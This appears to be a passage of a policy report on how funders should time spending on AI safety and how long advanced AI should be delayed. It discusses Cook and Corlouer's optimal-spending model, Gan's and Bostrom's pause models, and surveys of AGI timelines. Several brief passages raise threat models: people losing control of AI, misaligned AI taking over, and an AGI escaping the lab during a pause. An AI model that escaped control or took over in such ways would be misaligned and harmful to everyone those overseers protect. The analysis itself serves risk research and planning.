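### A model with influence in it

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model. It is also more relevant to governance because it separates research from influence over how people develop AI. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The model has six parts.

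1. *Money.* The funder starts with about $4 billion. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.
2. *Research.* This stock includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Yearly spending enters as its power 0.3, so doubling it adds only 23% more research that year. Half of the stock becomes obsolete in about 23 years.
3. *Influence.* The funder gains influence through personal connections or by getting policies passed. Yearly spending enters as its power 0.2, so doubling it adds only 15%. Half of the stock fades within 2.8 years, and competition makes new influence more expensive over time.
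4. *Preparedness.* Research R and influence I combine into a level of preparedness P = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ). The weight γ is the importance of research, and ρ determines how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values the scarcer one limits everything. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3.
5. *Success.* If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is 1/(1 + e^(−l(P − P₀))). This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when preparedness is far too low, steepest at P₀, and flat again when preparedness is ample. The constant l sets the steepness.
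6. *Timing.* For each year, the funder multiplies the chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year. It then discounts the result by 2% a year, because another disaster might make the work pointless, and adds up all the years.

The funder looks for the spending path that makes this sum as large as possible. This is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The method gives each stock a shadow price, the amount that one more unit on a given date would add to the sum. On the best path, the last dollar adds the same amount whether it is spent on research, spent on influence or saved. Cook and Corlouer fix the stocks at the start, and require that at the end no money is left and extra research or influence would add nothing to the sum. A computer then searches for a path that meets these starting and final conditions. The search may settle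 on a path that is better only than similar ones, so there may be better schedules than those they report.

The assumed returns alone imply that spending $100 million a year on research for ten years buys five times as much as spending $1 billion in one year, which counts against a last-minute rush. The decay of influence favours spending later, since only 8% of the influence the funder buys today remains after ten years.

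The table shows the average share of capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The figure in brackets is the resulting gain over a fixed plan of spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AGI would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. The essay gives more than one figure for two of the hard cases, so those appear as ranges.

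| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 6–8% (6%) | 5–9% (2%) |

Actual spending on AI risk was at most about 3% of capital a year at the time, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should probably spend faster in every case. Roughly half of the money went to research and half to influence.

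In the table, a harder problem favours faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is decades away. A funder with only a few years has little time to get off the flat part of the curve, while one with decades can let its capital grow and reach the steep part later. In the hard case with a 2050 median, though, the best schedule beats the fixed plan by under 2%, so the choice makes little difference.

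The S-shaped curve can also reverse Cotton-Barratt's result. Suppose the odds and totals are the same, with 10 units of work if AGI comes early and 100 if it comes late. If 10 units give a 2% chance of success and 100 give 50%, the early scenario is on the flat part of the curve, and an extra unit aimed at late arrival is worth about fifty times as much as one aimed at early arrival. If 10 units instead give a 50% chance and 100 give 98%, an extra unit aimed at early arrival is worth three times as much as one aimed at late arrival. A funder therefore needs to judge both how likely early arrival is and whether success is achievable if AGI comes early.

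### What changes the answer

Cook and Corlouer varied their inputs one at a time. A higher discount rate, weaker diminishing returns or more capital raises the best spending rate. With only a tenth of the assumed capital, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If capital grows more slowly, the best rate falls but stays above what funders were spending. The best rate rises whether accumulated research makes further research cheaper or more expensive, and Cook and Corlouer had no explanation for the rise when research becomes more expensive.

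They also tried adding a "fire alarm", a reliable warning that AGI is a known, short time away. Being able to spend 10% of its money in the six months after the warning improves the funder's prospects by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year improves them by 56%. Perhaps surprisingly, the alarm also raised the best rate of spending before the warning. However, Philip Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model. Entering money in dollars rather than millions of dollars can change whether late spending looks better or worse. Cook later acknowledged the problem but had not recalculated the results. The rates in the table assume no alarm.

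In the model, people who expect AGI soon should plan for a late arrival only in special cases, such as when success is now almost impossible but a few decades of preparation would make it likely. Some of them argue for doing so on the grounds that they can do nothing about an early arrival. Planning for an early arrival while expecting a late one makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. A funder should then spend quickly even if the median date for AGI is 2050. Many governance funders would say this describes their situation, since technical research cannot replace the influence needed to pass laws.

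*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much funders gain by correcting their timelines, using one forecast with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039. A funder that went from being nearly certain of the 2039 forecast to nearly certain of the 2027 one, and changed its spending to match, would improve its prospects by 40%. A funder that moved in the other direction would gain 20%. These gains were about as large as those from moving from the community's actual spending rate to the best one. When the problem was hard, funders who were wrongly confident of short timelines had the most to gain.

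Changing one's confidence in the earlier forecast by less than ten percentage points brought almost no benefit, and for someone undecided between the two forecasts, even a move from 40% to 60% changed little. A funder in this position can stop refining its forecast and start spending. At the time, the advice was to spend more under either forecast.

### Guesses, decay and other funders

The model has about forty adjustable inputs. Cook estimated them and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". To test how much the results depended on his estimates, he ran a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible. In that simulation, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still higher than the actual one, but far below 35%, the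 highest rate in the table. Cook warned that he had used few samples.

In a second model, Cook and Corlouer replaced money with a stock of capacity, meaning people, skills and trust. The community can let this stock grow or use it for direct work, most of which loses its value within a year. At first, it should use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if the median is 2030. It should do most of its direct work around the time AGI is likely to arrive. A community can therefore have good reason to spend money quickly on training and recruitment while saving its people's effort.

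Cook's treatment of influence deserves more doubt than it has received. He assumed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much. He also put the half-life of influence somewhere between about three months and five years. That range is reasonable for personal contacts in government or AI companies, who change jobs and priorities, but much less so for a law, which stays in force until somebody repeals it, even if new technology makes it less useful. With slower decay, early spending on legislation would look better than it does in the model.

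The model also assumes that the funder's actions don't affect when AGI arrives. This matters even more for governance, because the model leaves out the benefit of any extra time gained by a law that slows AI development. Cook and Corlouer doubted that anyone could delay an early arrival by much. They thought the model's biggest weakness was its assumption that nobody outside the funder's control does safety research. If academics and companies will do most of this research anyway, the funder's schedule matters less.

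In a comment on Cook and Corlouer's essay, Trammell thought the approach broadly right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect what AI developers do. For a foundation that controls only part of the budget, the problem becomes a game, because others respond to its choices. Suppose another donor plans to spend $100 million early, and the foundation adds $50 million. If the donor then cuts its early spending by $50 million and saves that money for later, early spending still totals $100 million, and the foundation has in effect paid for the donor's later work. An AI company might likewise spend less on safety research that a charity now pays for.

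Games of this kind quickly become too complicated to solve, which is why Trammell's own models are simpler. He also thought the mistakes in Cook and Corlouer's model were large enough to make its numbers unreliable, though he recommended the model as a starting point. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal and so behave roughly like one actor, which was more plausible in 2022 than it is now.

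### The money in 2026

More than half of the wealth behind Cook and Corlouer's $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published. The field has since attracted substantial funding from other sources. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $351 million to its AI safety work in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

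Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, with a little double counting, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Cook and Corlouer estimate that total spending on AI risk up to 2022 was about $365 million. The 2026 total is also more than the $1.4 billion that a funder with $4 billion would spend in a year at Cook and Corlouer's highest rate, 35%.

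Funders' capital has grown too, so it doesn't follow that they now spend too fast. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If 15% of that went to AI risk, as Cook assumed for an earlier group of donors, the 2026 total would be only about 3% of the new capital for AI risk, the rate Cook and Corlouer considered too low. The rate is certainly higher as a share of the money funders can use today. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that they are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which a fortune eventually runs out.

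The expected influx of money is a reason to give before it arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's results, adding $2 billion to the original $4 billion raises the overall measure of success by about 3.5 points per billion, but a further $34 billion raises it by only 0.8 points per billion. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, reached a similar conclusion from experience in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. He usually gives away half his income, and considered drawing on his savings to give more now because organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well. Coefficient Giving also values money an organisation receives today more than money it receives in two years.

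These arguments favour spending on growth and self-improvement, two of Ord's effects, but over two years instead of thirty. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropists can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the experts. Government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. Staff time now limits Coefficient Giving's expansion more than money does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that if AI research becomes automated very soon, the safety community will probably be unable to spend most of its resources effectively before then.

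The 2022 model also doesn't account for the fact that much of the new money is shares in AI companies. As the technology site TNW points out, funding for independent scrutiny now rises and falls with those companies' valuations. Funders will have plenty of money but little time if AI advances quickly, and more time but less money if it disappoints investors. If advanced AI arrives early, money may therefore be less scarce than Cotton-Barratt supposed, and trained people and finished plans more so.

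A foundation's spending should also depend on what other funders support. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half of Manifund's total, and the second-largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in an AI company. A smaller foundation should check what these two don't fund before it adopts a spending rate calculated for the whole field. If they already pay for work that assumes AGI within three years, then under the 1/x argument the smaller foundation has less reason to add to that work and more reason to support slower work.

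### When only months are left

Yearly budgets are too coarse if the dangerous period is very short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. The model uses a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that period if development continues at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from every later system. Gan then asks when a lab should take a 12-month pause, during which it moves computing power from capability research to safety research.

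The calculation is in effect a test of nearsightedness, in which Gan varies two effects. Later research may be more productive because stronger AI models help with it, and earlier findings may become less relevant as systems change.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best month |
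|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Even a tripling of research productivity is no reason to wait if early knowledge keeps its value, because starting late leaves the earlier systems unprotected. Waiting helps noticeably only when research improves and half the early knowledge becomes useless, and even then the lab loses just three points by starting too soon. Ord considered a much larger penalty for early work, a factor of ten or more, but over decades in which the whole approach to AI might change. Over 18 months, it is already fairly pessimistic about early work to assume that productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost. The result still depends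 on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds a similar pattern without a pause. It models a regulator that can move some computing power from a lab's customers to safety research, with a cap on the services customers lose. The best plan moves a larger share at the beginning, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. In some economic growth models, by contrast, society shifts towards safety later, as it becomes richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions: the danger ends after 18 months, lost services do the same harm at every date, and learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, whatever the total.

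A rule that moves computing power into safety research at the start of those 18 months must be in force before they begin. Drafting, passing and preparing to enforce it would have to happen earlier, when the evidence is weaker and fewer people see the need.

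## Theoretical models: how long should advanced AI be delayed?

If the foundation's treaty needs eight years and the danger arrives in five, pausing or slowing AI development could provide the three extra years needed. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the eventual launch of advanced AI, and on what happens to people in the meantime.

### When waiting pays

Damon Binder published a very simple model of this choice in 2021. It weighs the risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

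1. Before the launch, something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, may wipe humanity out. If this background risk is m per year, the chance of surviving until year t is e^(−mt).
2. The launch itself kills everyone with probability p. If it succeeds, humanity is safe for good.
3. The chance of a good outcome is therefore e^(−mt) × (1 − p).
4. Safety work reduces p at a proportional rate k. A little more waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by kp per year, but costs a share m of the chance that already exists, which is m(1 − p).

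Waiting therefore pays as long as

kp/(1 − p) > m

and the best moment to launch is when the two sides are equal, which happens at p = m/(m + k).

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 30 years. But an average person with 40 years left to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. For someone who wants to be alive for a successful launch, and so uses that figure instead of the extinction risk, the gain from waiting longer already equals the loss, and there is no reason to wait.

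| Delay | Launch risk | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | Chance that an average person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 92% | 72% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 95% | 59% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96% | 47% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95% | 29% |

Even by humanity's standard, the first decade of delay brings nearly three-quarters of the gain, and the third decade adds less than one percentage point. So someone who accepts these numbers should care a lot about getting a ten-year delay and rather little about extending it to thirty.

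The same reasoning works for a measure that takes effect all at once. Suppose the treaty would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10% after eight years, and that nothing else would change it. Delaying AI until then is worthwhile if e^(−8m) × 0.9 is greater than 0.8, where m is the annual background risk. This holds if m is below about 1.5%. The treaty is therefore easily worth waiting for if the aim is humanity's survival, but not if the aim is the survival of an average person.

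*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* makes the general point that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined. Binder's condition is more exact, since a high AI risk is no reason to wait if waiting doesn't reduce it. If k is only 1% a year, the best delay in the example is 79 years, but it improves humanity's chances by just four percentage points. The background risk may also grow during a delay, as synthetic biology and nanotechnology advance. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best delay shrinks from 30 years to eight.

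The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes a single decision-maker who can launch at any time. It allows only two outcomes, which excludes futures where people survive in misery. Nothing before the launch has value in itself, so billions of deaths from old age during a long delay don't count against waiting. The value of k is also an assumption. Time makes AI safer only if people use it to do research, negotiate or build institutions, so a pause without any such work would have all the drawbacks of delay and almost none of the benefit.

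The gap between the two standards is dangerous because a government or company head who cared only about personal survival would launch at a risk of 20%, when humanity as a whole should wait for 1%. Binder pointed out that spreading better safety techniques could then backfire. Suppose the risk is 30%, and this actor would wait about four years for it to fall to 20%. If a new technique cuts the risk to 19% today, the actor launches at once. The risk at launch falls only from 20% to 19%, and everyone else loses about four years in which they might have intervened.

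### Timing for people who are already alive

Bostrom works out the individual's standard in detail. His earlier writing helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, but here he adopts a *person-affecting* stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

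He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch brings medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The general condition is

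x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, it drops to 33%.

People can also launch later, when the risk is lower. If it starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest with a delay of

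t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Setting m₁ to zero turns this into Binder's condition, so the main change is that an individual's risk of death replaces the risk of extinction. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks and speeds of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
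|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong found the misprint by running the model again.)

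Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If safety progress is very fast, a year or two is enough. If there is almost none, people die during the delay while AI becomes hardly any safer.

Bostrom then adds *discounting*, which means valuing a year of life less the later it comes. This lengthens the delays, because it reduces the value of living for centuries much more than the value of the next few decades. With a 50% risk and 1% annual safety progress, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch now. With 50% annual progress, the best delay stays between three and four years under all three sets of assumptions. The result is therefore much more sensitive to these assumptions when safety research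 is slow.

On this view, people should accept large risks. In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom combines the 3% discount rate and the better quality of life with risk aversion, so that each extra year is worth less to somebody who already expects many. With 10% annual progress, anyone who starts from a risk of 50% or more should launch once the risk falls to about 21%.

Older and younger people also have conflicting interests, which averages don't show. With a 50% risk and 10% annual progress, Bostrom's basic formula gives a delay of about four months for a person with ten years left to live, and nearly thirteen years for one with sixty. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

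### When a pause should come

In the models discussed so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to improve in a burst just after AGI is built and before it is widely deployed, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his schedules, the risk falls at an annual rate of 5% until AGI arrives, 70% for the next three or four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

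On that schedule, a 1.3-year pause that begins when AGI arrives cuts the risk by 48%, while 1.3 years of safety work before AGI cuts it by less than 7%. With AGI five years away, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years if launching today would carry a 50% risk, and five years if launching today would carry a 95% risk. In the 50% case, a planner who could also speed up development should build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that anyone can shift the arrival of AGI by much, and expects the length of the pause to be easier to choose.

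He also finds that a pause works better when its end depends on evidence. In his model, researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail the test. On the schedule above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allow an earlier launch. This is an argument against writing a fixed expiry date into a moratorium, provided the tests are informative and the people in charge will act on the results.

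The advice to hurry first follows almost directly from the assumed burst, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that AGI is harmless until its owners deploy it. If the system could escape from the laboratory, or if thieves could copy it, the pause itself would be dangerous. One LessWrong reader compared Bostrom's strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. *The Closing Window* judged the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model to be one of the steps that are almost impossible to reverse, which is a reason to stop before that point. In Gan's 18-month model, where systems are already dangerous during development, a lab likewise loses little by pausing too early.

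A late pause also needs somebody able to impose it. A leading company can pause by itself until a rival catches up, and Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically. But he puts the current lead at a few months, too short for most of the pauses he calculates. A longer pause requires a government order or an agreement between rivals. He suggests that the United States and China, if they were about equally advanced, might suspend large training runs for a limited period and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres were idle.

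A late pause needs early preparation, as does a rule that moves computing power into safety research. Before the pause begins, officials must have the legal power to halt a deployment, tests they trust and an inspection method that both countries accept.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom stresses that his models treat timing as a knob that somebody can turn, and that real attempts to turn it could make matters worse. He lists fourteen ways in which this might happen. Several of them concern timing:

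- A pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, so the next warning carries less weight.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. When it ends, AI leaps forward and society has had no practice with the intermediate systems.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent. The people with influence may always be those who are healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even as one generation replaces another.

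A ban might also push development into less scrupulous countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. A system strict enough to prevent this might drift towards totalitarianism. Bostrom thinks government moratoriums are more prone to such problems than a company's voluntary pause. A global ban with effective inspections would reduce the danger of secret military projects, but would be the hardest kind to end.

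One critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that many of the items on Bostrom's list describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also restrict chips and algorithms and would end when there was broad agreement to end it. This is partly fair, but a funder can only choose which campaign to support, so it has to take into account the chance that the campaign leads to a failed pause. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to his list, and he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, for example by making funding for safety research look like the moderate option. The list is most useful for designing a pause, which should cover military projects and computing power and specify what evidence would end it.

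### Whose survival counts?

Most of Bostrom's critics object to his starting point, the person-affecting stance. On LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by that stance every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand.

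Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He includes it in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share the decision, and thinks it useful to work out what each would recommend. He agreed that concern for children favours delay, but said that concern for ageing parents favours haste. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

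Even a small concern for future generations changes the result. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay grows from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the optimal delay is at least 28 years in every case the reader examined. Bostrom's short delays are therefore optimal only for people who give no weight to future generations, and few people may fit that description.

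Another objection is that the simple model ignores the difference between a risk to everyone and a risk to each person. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that the model then rates a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people, because both have the same effect on life expectancy. Yet almost anybody would reject a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The gamble with everyone's life is arguably worse, because the survivors of the killing could at least rebuild.

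Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He also said that killing a random part of the population would produce very unequal outcomes and may differ morally from letting technology advance. The critic noted that the problem also affects the later models. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and 5% annual progress, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. The surgery comparison has the same weakness, because a failed operation, unlike an AI catastrophe, does not also kill the patient's grandchildren.

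Some readers accepted the person-affecting stance but thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to save the living. If medicine slowed ageing without AGI, far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom does model this possibility. In his scenario where AGI already exists and carries a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and to 14.9 if people also discount the future at only 1.5% a year. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the speed of safety research in great detail. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of full AGI might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. This matters to funders because research on ageing would weaken the strongest argument against delay.

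The mathematician Olle Häggström's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom does not mention consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom says that an analysis of future generations must wait for later work, and Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while others use them. In his view, researchers are responsible for which part of an argument they publish first.

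Bostrom told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is true, but consent also affects the timing, because asking people takes time. In Binder's example, humanity would lose less than 0.2 percentage points of its chance of survival by spending two years on a worldwide consultation, even if safety did not improve in the meantime. By the individual's standard, the loss would be about four points. Anyone who thinks the public should decide therefore has a reason, independent of technical research, to want a pause.

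### Would extinction end everything of value?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize (and not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), challenges the longtermist case for delay. Longtermists usually argue that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a tiny reduction in its probability matters more than getting new technology a few years sooner. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. But an AI that replaced humanity might build a large civilisation of its own. If its members were conscious and flourishing, much less would be lost by strictly impartial utilitarian standards. He concludes that the usual argument depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

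Without that preference, he says, the question is mostly about people alive today, who would lose years of medical progress to a delay. He thinks acceleration is better for them if the extinction risk is below about 15%, and grants that delay is reasonable if it is above about 50%. He also allows that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that AI systems would not be conscious or would pursue worse goals, but he has seen few serious attempts to do so.

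Commenters replied that Barnett had shifted the burden of proof, since he offered no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett considered the uncertainty symmetrical, because such a civilisation might also be more valuable. Others said they value humanity's survival for its own sake, and many non-utilitarians would agree.

Binder's model gives an idea of how much hangs on this dispute. Suppose a world run by AI after humanity's extinction would be worth a fraction v of a successful human future. The effective launch risk is then (1 − v) × p. In the original example, with a 20% risk, 10% progress and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay changes as follows:

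| Value of an AI civilisation relative to a human one | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years |
| 50% | 23 years |
| 90% | 7 years |
| 95% | About one month |

Someone who thinks AI successors would be worth half as much as humanity should still want a delay of more than two decades. Barnett's argument removes the longtermist case for waiting only if the expected value of AI successors is very close to, or greater than, that of human descendants.

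## Forecasts and expert surveys: how much time is there to act?

The foundation needs AI to slow down only if its measures would otherwise come too late. Many people who work on AI governance expect slow measures to come too late, because they think rapid AI progress is leaving less time to act. Their argument has three premises.

1. Rapid progress brings dangerous AI capabilities sooner.
2. Past some point, those capabilities make AI much harder to govern, or impossible.
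3. Governance measures have lead times, which do not get shorter when AI speeds up.

If all three are true, every acceleration of AI leaves fewer measures that can still work, and the slowest drop out first.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Forecasts and measurements can show whether capabilities are arriving sooner, provided they cover dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons or automating AI research. Showing that governing AI gets harder requires explaining what would change and at what level of capability. Only the record of past laws and treaties can show how long such measures take. Most surveys ask when AGI will arrive, which is at best a rough guide to the window, because a dangerous ability could come years before AGI, and AGI could arrive while governments still have some control.

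### A panel that expects AGI around mid-century

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote sets a different bar, the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

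The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% to account for this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

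No agreed test for AGI exists, so the question is also partly about the panel's judgement. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. Somebody who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress is not giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out this confusion. The AGI question is less ambiguous, but the answers still combine a forecast about AI with a guess about how the panel will judge it.

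### Safety leaders who expect it by 2033

People who work on AI risk expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed its attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not companies had adopted it. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. No respondent's 50% date was later than 2045, which is five years before the LEAP experts' median.

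The gap makes a large difference to the foundation. We assume for now that the window closes when AGI arrives, and that a law would take effect in 2030 and a treaty in 2034. On the safety leaders' figures, the law has about a 25% chance of being late, and the treaty will probably be late. On LEAP's figures, even the treaty has less than a 20% chance of being late.

Attendees' priorities also varied with their timelines. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into the risk that misaligned AI takes over, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The group as a whole most wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 favouring an increase. Attendees ranked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States highest among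 the fields deserving significantly more money, and technical safety research tenth of fourteen. The survey had no question on whether quick measures deserve more support than slow ones, so the results show a preference for governance but not which kind.

One critic argued that the organisers had partly chosen people who already shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that group, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted that the event drew a particular crowd, but replied that attendees' votes had made most of the memos prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also found the question about resources ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others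 may have divided a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. This ambiguity could explain part of the result on misaligned AI.

### Why the dates differ

The wording of a survey question alone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of this 69-year gap must come from how the survey worded the question. Even with a single definition, different phrasings shifted the answers by ten to fifteen years.

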